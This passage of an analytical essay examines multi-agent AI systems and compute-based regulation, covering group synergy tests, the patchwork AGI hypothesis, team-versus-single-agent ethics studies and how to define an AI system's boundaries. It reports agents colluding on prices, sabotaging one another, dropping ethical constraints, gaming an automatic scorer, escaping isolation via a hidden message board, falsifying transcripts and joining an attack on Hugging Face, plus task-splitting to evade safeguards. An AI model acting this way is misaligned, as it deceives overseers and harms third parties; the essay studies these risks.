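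One of Riedl's tests compares the whole group with its members as predictors of what happens next. Let V be the group's error in one round (its total minus the target), V′ its error in the next round, and X₁ to X₁₀ the individual guesses, each measured from an equal share of the target. I(A; B) is the number of bits that A provides about B. The score is

I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + … + I(X₁₀; V′)]

A positive score means that the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the ten guesses provide separately, added together. Redundancy lowers the score, so a negative score does not prove that a group lacks synergy. If ten agents always guessed alike and each guess provided half a bit, the score would be 0.5 − 5 = −4.5.

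Another test measures, for every pair of agents, the information about their next guesses that is available only by combining their current guesses. Riedl compared both measures with results from shuffled data because small samples can produce apparent synergy by chance.

Across all the groups, both tests showed more synergy than in the shuffled data, but the evidence for individual groups was weaker. On the whole-group test, about 3.5% of groups showed significant synergy at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce, so the whole-group result depends on pooling many groups. On the test of pairs, 37% of groups showed significant synergy with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the prompt to consider others.

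The prompts had clearer effects on how the agents behaved. Personas made the agents differ consistently, with some regularly guessing lower than others. The prompt to consider others increased these differences and aligned the agents with the group's task. The current guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only when the agents had that prompt. Three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair among them, which suggests that much of the new coordination was redundant.

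None of this significantly changed how often the groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but having more of both did (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs members who contribute different things towards the same goal.

The results also depend on how the data are processed. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two, correcting for each agent's trend over time left significant synergy in pairs under the plain and persona prompts, but not under the prompt to consider others. Correcting for the behaviour of simple halving programs gave the reverse result. Riedl considers the second correction stricter, but the conflict makes it hard to say which prompt produces the most synergy.

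Riedl says the study does not try to show that teams beat single agents. In this game they almost certainly don't. One agent that chose the total directly could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range. In preliminary tests with 3 to 15 agents, each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. The groups had to overcome a difficulty that existed only because ten agents shared control of the total.

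### How smaller models did

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. For three of them, the developers have published parameter counts and the approximate number of training tokens (15 trillion for Llama 3.1 and 36 trillion for Qwen3), which is enough to estimate training compute.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Wins, plain prompt | Wins, personas | Wins, personas and considering others |
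|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 × 10^23 | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6 × 10^24 | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 5 × 10^24 | 51% | 71% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not disclosed | 60% | 75% | 71% |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3 are below the EU threshold by these estimates. Riedl found that they won about as often as GPT-4.1 and showed strong signs of synergy, so this kind of coordination does not require a model above the threshold.

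Llama-3.1-8B, trained with about a ninth of the larger Llama's compute, mostly failed. Its groups swung between totals that were too high and too low, and rarely broke out of this pattern. The agents differed from one another in at least 80% of groups, so difference alone was not enough for success. The prompt to consider others lowered the success rate. Riedl attributes the model's failures to a limited ability to reason about what other agents will do. Synergy tests on its groups gave mixed results.

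Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, had a different problem. After feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, an agent sometimes reread the instructions endlessly because it failed to account for the other agents changing their guesses. Riedl reduced this by instructing agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering, so the Qwen3 results come from a slightly different prompt.

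### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. It argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that has this general ability even though none of its members does. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as one system, which its developer can test before release.

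The hypothesis is based on the uneven skills of AI agents. A model may solve a doctoral-level problem and then fail an easy one. Agents differ even more than the models they run on, because developers give them different tools and scaffolding (the software that guides an agent through a task). Scaffolding designed for one field can make an agent worse at others. In a large enough collection of agents, some will be strong where others are weak.

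As their next premise, Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents. They expect custom models to remain available at a slightly lower price even if frontier models become much cheaper.

The specialists must also be able to work together, so agents from different developers need shared protocols for communicating. Tomašev and colleagues name the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange messages and tasks. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later. If it becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than the safeguards.

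Finally, the network needs a way to send each task to a suitable agent, such as an orchestrator or a market in which agents buy one another's services. A network might become an AGI gradually as it gains skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about an AGI that forms without anyone intending or noticing it.

Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that very advanced abilities would probably come from many limited AI services working together. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also argue that systems of agents are a route to AGI. They argue mathematically for dividing tasks among agents, and observe that no single model leads on every benchmark.

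That observation supports a weaker kind of joint ability than the hypothesis may suggest. A network could consist of ten specialists that can each do a different tenth of all human tasks, and a router that sends each request to the right one. The network would be general even though no member is, but each request would go to a specialist that could handle it alone, so the network would do no task better than its best member at that task. To solve a problem that defeats every specialist, the agents would have to combine their work on it.

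The hypothesis also does not cover training compute. An agent that falls short of AGI may still run on a model above every legal threshold, and most of the network's ability might come from such agents. The hypothesis therefore supports the case against thresholds only if the cheap specialists run on sub-threshold models. If they do, some of those models might avoid even the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models, because a narrow enough model may not count as one.

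### The financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate joint ability with four agents that produce a financial analysis. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results into a summary. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group can do this analysis although no single member can.

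The conclusion is true of these agents as described, but only because each has different tools. If all four run on the same model, a developer could give one instance the search engine, the document reader and the code interpreter and have it do the steps in turn. In that case the example shows a division of labour. It would show a new ability only if the single agent still failed with all the tools and as much time as the group.

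Kim and colleagues came close to that comparison in their financial analysis tests. The best group was much more reliable than a single agent with the same tools, but the single agent already succeeded about a third of the time. Some or all of the models may have exceeded the EU threshold.

Genewein and colleagues, including Franklin, who co-authored the patchwork hypothesis, accept much of this point. They write that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, since it usually comes from giving a general model a particular prompt. They think the efficiency gains often come from working in parallel.

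Divided tools can still matter for safety. A company may let one agent read confidential files and another send emails, so that neither can leak the files alone. If the agents can exchange messages, they can leak the files together, even though the model behind them has gained no skill.

### Objections to the hypothesis

The most direct objection is that a general model may learn the specialists' skills before any network combines them. A developer can train one model on law, programming and biology, and Li found in experiments with GPT-4o mini that a single agent could often replace a small team by taking on its roles in turn. *AGIs as collectives* describes an alternative in which the members of a group are fairly similar and each is generally intelligent by itself. Such a group might achieve more than one member could alone, but a single model would have become generally capable first.

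Tomašev and colleagues reply with their argument about cost, which explains why specialists might remain in use alongside a general model, but not why the network would become general first. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score is also falling quickly, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year in studies cited by Genewein and colleagues.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year, which they consider conservative. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A general model that replaced a group of specialist models might then fall below the American thresholds itself, and regulators would face the same gap without any group of agents.

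Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may be copies of one base model, which would make them easier to coordinate. But copies are less likely to have the complementary skills on which the hypothesis depends. A network of different specialists has more skills to combine, though combining them is probably harder, which adds to the coordination costs described earlier.

Another objection is that the network's ability may come from one strong orchestrator. In *SwarmBench*, cheap models scored twice as high when GPT-5.4 orchestrated them as when a small Qwen model did. If a network needs a frontier model as its orchestrator, that model's developer already has legal duties, and removing the model might disable the network.

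Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a patchwork AGI could form without a central orchestrator, through direct requests between agents or through a market. Riedl's agents coordinated without a leader, but the problem was very simple and the smallest model usually failed. Buyers in a market would also need to judge whether a seller's work is good, which may be hard for weaker models.

It is also harder to attribute an ability to a network of models if the network can ask people for help, because the ability may be theirs. Riedl and Rosas describe a study in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI model. Even on questions the model could not solve alone, people did better with its help than without it. The study was not about training compute, but it shows that a joint ability may come from a person and a single model.

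Tomašev and colleagues concede that human help could make the idea trivial, so they look at who sets the goals. If the agents choose the objectives and coordinate the work, and people supply only narrow expertise or physical labour, they would still call the network a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. This distinction seems reasonable for a definition, but it may be hard to apply. For example, a person the network hires to check one calculation might notice that the whole plan is wrong, and the network would then have relied on human judgement.

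It might also be unclear when a patchwork AGI has emerged. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide range of fields. They would also monitor the hardest tasks that groups complete and look for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. Heavy traffic alone would not establish a joint ability, because the agents could just be doing more of the same work. A tester would have to give each member the network's tools and a comparable budget, and show that it still could not do the task alone.

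## Whether a group of well-behaved agents behaves well

Developers usually test an agent alone to find out whether it will lie, cheat or help someone do harm. According to the third premise in the case against model-based thresholds, such tests are not enough, because nobody can infer how a group will behave from how its members behave.

The claim worth testing is that agents that behave well alone may behave badly together, often enough that someone has to test the group as well. The premise is too strong if taken literally. If ten agents translate ten documents and never communicate, a tester who knows how one behaves knows how all ten will.

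### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures into three types. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to act together to reach it. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though cooperating would have left some of them better off and none worse off. In collusion, agents that should compete, such as sellers in a market, cooperate instead.

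Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination by having two simulated drivers clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left, so each driver would have behaved correctly in its own country. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while two ordinary copies failed in only 2 of 40. GPT-3.5, an early model, is very probably below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but GPT-4 Vision, which described the scenes to both drivers, is probably above it.

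Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of one Claude model came into conflict. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Each agent's instruction was innocent, and testing one agent alone would have shown only a program being rewritten.

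Anthropic also observed collusion in a pricing game. Between three and eight agents sold goods at the same cost to each agent, and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent pursues its own goal more effectively. If this is right, groups of sub-threshold models will have more accidents from miscoordination than groups of more capable models, but do less damage through conflict and collusion.

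### Twelve tasks for one agent or a team

A team can also share a goal, finish the job together, and still cause harm that one of its members would have avoided working alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. Their teams, which they call AI organizations, are groups of agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. In each of the 12 tasks, solutions that bring better business results tend to be less ethical.

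Ten of the tasks are requests to a consultancy. Shen and colleagues based them on the largest recent enforcement actions by ten American federal agencies, so each request describes a business problem that a real company allegedly solved by breaking the law. In one, a regional bank wants to expand and raise its profits. Countrywide Financial allegedly pursued those goals through discriminatory lending, and paid $335 million to settle the case.

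The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns email one another over several rounds, and a communications director writes the proposal. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and must simulate a discussion among them before it writes. This makes it less likely that the difference comes from role-playing rather than teamwork.

A language model graded each proposal twice. It judged business value using the scoring guide of a consulting competition, and ethics using eight principles adapted from Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The ethics score therefore measures whether an agent follows its developer's published standard, and Shen and colleagues do not present it as a measure of ethics in general.

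The other two tasks went to a software team in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents. One was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles to get as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tend to get more views. The other was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues didn't need a grader for these tasks, because they could run the finished programs on new articles and patients and count the false stories recommended and the sepsis cases missed.

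With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics, on average across the tasks. On the consultancy's 1-to-7 ethics scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Single agents also refused requests more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, the gap fell to 2.27 points, so refusals account for about 22% of the original gap. On a request to expand a social media platform, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 and organizations 3.41.

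A model that grades ethics may simply reward cautious wording. To check this, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the consultancy proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. The raters did not know who had written which. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organizations' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' averaged 0.72. The model's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, so the human raters also favored the single agents, but by a somewhat smaller margin. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and they did not assess the software tasks.

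The gap does not seem to depend much on how the agents are arranged. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, varying who reported to whom, who could email whom and how specialised the roles were. These choices made little difference to the scores. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more.

### How the ethical constraints disappeared

The transcripts suggest two causes. The first is that the task is divided. A manager that splits up a project writes a short description of each part, and the agents doing the work tend not to apply constraints that the description leaves out. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that prepared financial projections or searched the web did their part without considering ethics. A single agent working alone saw the whole request and always discussed its ethics.

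The effect is visible in the finished software. In 30 of 50 runs on the news task, the single agent's software combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines. In 37 of 50 runs, the team's software relied on a language model, almost always without an explicit safeguard.

The second cause is that objections did not spread among the agents. In the consultancy, agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to them. They also stopped writing to colleagues who refused to take part. The communications director therefore heard mostly from agents willing to continue. In the software team, one coding agent devised a strategy that promoted as much misinformation as possible and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but it deferred to the first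 and approved the strategy without mentioning the inconsistency.

Anthropic found a similar obstacle in a test without ethical content. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on most of the Claude models did so in only 17% to 36% of cases, although groups running on Mythos 5 reached about 85%. A fact known to only one agent may not change a group's decision, whether it concerns a job candidate or a breach of the law.

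These causes qualify the third premise. A tester who gives one agent the whole request and sees a responsible proposal will be misled about the team. But if the tester gives the agent only its narrow subtask, it might well leave out the ethical question. The tester can then predict the group's conduct from that of its members, provided their roles are known in advance. In an open-ended team, the manager writes the subtasks during the work, so nobody can test them all beforehand.

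### Newer Claude models and OpenAI's models

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had evaluated for safe behaviour as an agent. The table gives the organizations' ethics score minus the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten requests) | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

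The gap between single agents and teams nearly closed on two of the three types of task. On the third, both recommended fewer false stories with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1, but the gap did not change.

Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores on the consultancy requests whether it worked alone or in an organization. Because OpenAI does not train its models on Claude's constitution, Shen and colleagues regraded the proposals against OpenAI's published principles and found differences on only some of the requests. GPT-5-mini organizations were less effective than single agents because their agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly.

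The improvement with Opus 4.5 did not turn into a trend. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested five Claude models on the sepsis and news tasks with a project manager and eight coding agents. In their version of the sepsis task, the program has to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treatment and $500 for each discharge, even a perfect choice of patients costs

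(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents cannot meet both goals and have to decide which one to sacrifice.

The share of sepsis cases caught by teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who knew a model's gap on one of these tasks could have predicted almost nothing about its gap on the other.

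Srinivasan and colleagues judge the team against the single agent's choice. A team that misses more cases of sepsis also spends less, which was one of its two stated goals, so some of the difference between the team and the single agent reflects priorities. That is a weak defence of the team in this task, because the instructions describe a missed case as fatal.

### Giving one agent responsibility for the whole

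Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Agents in a team were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice the patients it missed, or to fix the problem when they did notice. On the sepsis task, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the five models. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The same behaviours explained the gap less well on the news task.

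Each agent can follow its instructions correctly while nobody takes responsibility for the overall result. An agent that stays within its assigned part is not necessarily at fault. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrote other agents' code whenever it saw fit could also do harm.

Srinivasan and colleagues added a group chat, had the agents review each other's code, and told the reviewers to look for dangers in the system as a whole, but these obvious remedies did not work reliably. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager first wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one coding agent was then responsible for the safety of the entire program and could change any file. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent in every case except Opus 4.6 on the news task, where a gap of 8 points remained.

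The remedy changed the prompts and roles, not the models. Two companies could therefore build teams of agents on the same model, and one team could be much safer than the other even though every test of the model itself would give the same results.

### What this implies for weaker models

Anthropic has not published the training compute of any of these Claude models. Epoch AI's estimate for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet is above the EU threshold, so the later models very probably are too. GPT-4.1 is probably above it as well. GPT-5-mini may be below it, but agents built on it could barely run a consultancy. Nobody has measured how differently single agents and working teams behave when they run on a model confirmed to be below any threshold.

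There are some reasons to expect a smaller gap between how models behave alone and in teams. On the sepsis task, the two weakest Claude models behaved almost the same in both settings. A team that cannot pass messages reliably, like GPT-5-mini's, is also unlikely to carry out an ambitious plan, harmful or not. This offers little lasting protection, because an engineer could write a short program to format and deliver the emails.

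Other results suggest the opposite. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, older models were worse at recognising and ending the conflict. In another Anthropic test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. If weaker models are easier to mislead, one faulty or hostile agent could do more damage to a group of them.

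The size of the gap can also be misleading. It measures how much worse agents behave in a team than alone, and a model that already behaves badly alone has little room to get worse. GPT-4.1 had no consistent gap because its single agents already scored low. A small model with little safety training might show no gap and still produce worse proposals than a team of Claude agents.

The third premise matters less for someone who intends harm, because they can use models that are not well-behaved to begin with. Many small models have downloadable parameters, so a criminal can pick one that has no safety training or remove the training it has. The premise matters mainly for companies that assemble agents for ordinary purposes and trust the tests that each model has passed.

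Even so, a malicious user can use a team of agents to get past a good model's safety training. Shen and colleagues also ran their tasks with instructions to ignore ethics. On the sepsis task, single Opus 4.1 agents consistently refused to discharge patients whose lives would be in danger, but organizations of agents running on the same model were more willing to put costs first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

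In July 2026, a large group of agents formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity evaluation, each in an environment the company believed was isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

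About 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They worked together to get the evaluation's automatic scorer to accept a false solution, and the attack grew out of that project. The agents appear to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. On the day the attack took off, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in, usually soon after finding it. In their recorded reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the common effort and were generally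 inclined to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others.

The incident supports the third premise in one respect, because testing an agent on its own could not have shown how it would respond to hundreds of others already taking part in an attack. Wijk and colleagues also judge that the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a long time.

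The incident is better evidence that a group can spread and enlarge misconduct than that it can create misconduct among agents that behave well on their own. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 were therefore among the worse-behaved of tens of thousands of agents. Anderson adds that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests.

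The agents in the incident also ran on a frontier developer's models, about 95% on an unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the unreleased model as a research prototype for internal use. OpenAI has not disclosed either model's training compute, but both very probably exceed the EU threshold and may exceed the American ones. Agents on much weaker models might not have found one another, and would probably not have got far with the attack.

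According to Anderson, OpenAI believes the agents deferred to their peers partly because the company had trained them to work as sub-agents under an orchestrator. A developer can train a model of any size this way.

### The case that many narrow agents are safer

Some researchers, by contrast, argue that dividing work among many limited agents is safer than giving all of it to one powerful model.

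Eric Drexler made an early version of this argument in 2019, as part of his case for building AI from many limited services. Each service does a bounded task and then stops. A service that translates documents or designs engine parts does not need long-term goals, and people can decide how to combine the services' results. Drexler also argued that harmful collusion among AI systems is fragile. The systems would need a shared aim and a way to coordinate, and each would have to rely on the others not to expose the plan. Developers could disrupt these conditions by using systems with different designs and knowledge, limiting what they remember, and having them check one another.

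MAKER is an extreme case of the division Drexler had in mind, though its agents, which each handled a single move in a puzzle, were copies of one model. Meyerson and colleagues argue that agents with such a limited view are easier to audit and less able to collude. An auditor can compare an agent's single answer with the rules. An agent trying to cause damage would not know whether its move was important, and would have to win a vote against other instances to have any effect.

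Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, also suggest that the interactions between agents may be easier to govern than the inner workings of one opaque model. Agents exchange messages and files, which an overseer can record, delay or block, while a single model reasons in billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. An overseer can also remove one faulty agent and keep the rest running, whereas a fault in a single model affects everything it does.

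None of the experiments described here compares many limited systems with one that is far more capable, which is the choice Drexler and the others have in mind. Shen and Srinivasan compared a team with one copy of the same model. A team of small models could behave worse than a single small model and still be much less dangerous than one very powerful model that had learned to deceive its developers.

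### Limited views, fragile collusion and readable messages

Each part of the argument depends on a testable assumption. The first is that agents are safer when they see little. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, a narrow view contributed to the trouble, because agents that saw only their own part did not consider the ethics of the whole. An auditor who examined those agents one at a time could have found every financial projection and web search acceptable.

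People can exploit the same weakness deliberately. Anderson describes a cyber espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group had Claude divide the work into subtasks that looked harmless and assign them to Claude sub-agents. Anthropic's safeguards missed the harmful purpose because no single subtask revealed it. Limiting what each agent can see prevents an agent from carrying out a harmful plan of its own, but it doesn't protect against a person with such a plan, and it makes the agents less likely to object.

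The second assumption is that collusion is fragile. This is more convincing for a mixture of different models than for copies of one. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents starting on a shared project independently chose the same name for their branch, a separate version of the code. Agents this similar may be able to coordinate without communicating. The sellers in the pricing game saw only public prices and still ended up charging the same price. A system made of many copies of one sub-threshold model lacks the diversity that Drexler recommended.

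The July incident is a warning against relying on isolation, which was supposed to make collusion impossible there. It applies less to systems like MAKER. OpenAI's agents could run programs for days and explore the network around them, while MAKER's agents could only return a short text for a program to check. Without tools, memory or a way to write to each other, MAKER's agents had very little opportunity to build a message board.

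The third assumption is that people can oversee the interactions. The July incident gives some support to both sides. People could interpret the agents' messages, and the investigators established what the agents had done and much of their reasoning. If a single model had planned the same attack in one long chain of thought, the investigators would have had no messages to other agents to compare with its reasoning.

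But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of AI computing analysing roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and some of those agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Records of messages help an overseer only if a person or a reliable program reads them in time, and this analysis took place after the attack. Anderson reports that OpenAI had earlier cleared the original message board without detecting it, and that the agents later set it up again.

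### Pipelines and open-ended teams

Much of the disagreement concerns two kinds of system. In a designed pipeline, an engineer decides in advance what each agent does, in what order, and what information passes between them. In an open-ended team, the agents make many of these decisions themselves.

The third premise is mostly false for a simple pipeline. An ordinary program controls what every agent sees, so the engineer can test each step with the kind of input it will receive. MAKER ran on a model that is probably below the EU threshold, and tests of single moves predicted the full run well. The remaining risks are that the agents share errors and that the pipeline has a harmful purpose, which the engineer would know but the agents might not.

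Shen and colleagues tested organizations that fall between the two kinds. The researchers assigned the roles and decided who could contact whom, but the agents chose how to divide the work and whose emails to answer. Ethical constraints and objections disappeared at those points. In the July incident, the agents decided almost everything, including whether to form a group, and their conduct was the hardest to predict.

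Teams are also less predictable when their members work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday situations in which several users share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. They tested frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, some or all of which may exceed the EU threshold. In all four environments, the users as a group did worse when each had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them, and some teams stalled as they grew.

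The remedies differed between environments. Agents that shared a budget did better with an appointed leader and clearly stated priorities, while agents that handled food orders did better when they could not order until they had read their messages. Both changes fix in advance a decision that the agents would otherwise make, which makes the team a little more like a pipeline.

This limits what the group can do. An engineer can build a pipeline only for work whose steps are known beforehand, and a group of small models confined to such pipelines would rarely rival a model above a threshold on open-ended problems. To plan their own work, the agents need some freedom to divide tasks, send messages and change their approach, and each of these freedoms makes tests of the individual members a poorer guide to what the group will do.

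## Where one AI system ends and another begins

If tests of individual agents cannot predict what a team will do, lawmakers could attach duties to the team instead. They would then have to define which agents belong to it.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented case set in 2030. A user lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult another company's AI service. Other agents, running on a small open model, survey nearby networks. A voice assistant and an online mapping service also take part. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the agents running on the small model no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

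Arbel and colleagues distinguish two reasons for identifying AI agents. "Thin" identity connects each action to a person who can answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out agents with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can aim penalties at the agents themselves. These purposes can require different boundaries. The name on the user's account might be enough to find someone to sue, but it would not show which agents were working together.

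### Five tests and five hard cases

A rule could treat several agents as one system on the basis of any of these tests:

- common ownership: one person or company controls the agents;
- shared goal: the agents' work serves a single objective;
- shared orchestrator: one agent or program assigns their tasks and combines the results;
- regular communication: the agents exchange messages or files more often than some set rate;
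- shared infrastructure: the agents run on the same computers or cloud account.

The table applies the tests to five cases. One company runs 10,000 copies of a model, each serving a different customer. A product sends each request to one of three suppliers' models. A user's script runs two open models on the user's own computer, one to write code and the other to check it. One firm's agent hires another firm's agent to translate a single contract. Agents from many firms buy and sell services in an open market.

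| Case | Ownership | Goal | Orchestrator | Communication | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 copies | One system | Separate | Separate | Separate | One system |
| Routed product | Disputed | Separate | Disputed | Separate | Separate |
| User's script | One system | One system | One system | One system | One system |
| Hired agent | Separate | Disputed | One system | Separate | Separate |
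| Open market | Separate | Separate | Separate | One system | Disputed |

Ownership is the easiest test to check when companies keep records of who pays for each account. But under this test, 10,000 copies with one owner count as one system whether they are holding unrelated conversations or all working on one theorem. The test also leaves out the hired agent. In the routed product, the suppliers own the models while the product's maker chooses what each instance does, so a rule would have to specify which kind of control counts. Some owners will also hide their ownership. Arbel and colleagues point out that starting a new instance is far easier than creating a shell company, and that even careful users have a reason to prefer agents that can't be traced to them.

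A shared goal comes closer to what makes a group powerful, because it distinguishes the 10,000 conversations from 10,000 agents working on one theorem. But outsiders cannot easily observe a goal. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, each sub-agent had a harmless-looking subtask, so an inspector who asked the agents about their goals would have missed the goal of the whole campaign. The hired translator is also ambiguous, because the translator helps with the other firm's project but only to earn a fee.

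The orchestrator test suits products such as the Kimi swarm, and European guidance already contains something similar. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor reserves the term "agentic AI" for an orchestrator that coordinates several communicating sub-agents. Osmond and Jego object that a single agent with tools can already act with little supervision. The description also leaves out groups of peers, which weakens it as a boundary for composite systems. The routed product is a borderline case too, because the router assigns requests but does not combine the answers.

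The communication test can produce enormous systems. If agent A exchanges messages with B, and B with C, all three belong together. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed around 1960 how quickly such chains join up when links are random. If each agent has c links on average, the largest connected cluster in a very large network contains a share S of all the agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

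In a random network where agents average fewer than one link each, every cluster is tiny compared with the network. At an average of 1.5 links, the largest cluster contains about 58% of the agents, and at two links about 80%. Real markets are not random, but a regulator who changed the definition of "regular" from ten messages a day to one might turn thousands of small systems into a single huge one.

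Defining a system by communication can also put victims and culprits in the same system. In one variation of Arbel and colleagues' story, a criminal uses fifteen open-model agents to trap an innocent Claude agent, and all of them exchange messages. Yet the communication test would miss the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game that matched each other's prices just by reading public listings.

One advantage of using shared infrastructure as the test is that a cloud company can see it. However, unrelated customers often use the same data centre, and a user can split a two-model system by renting one model from another provider. The system would then fail the test even though it worked exactly as before.

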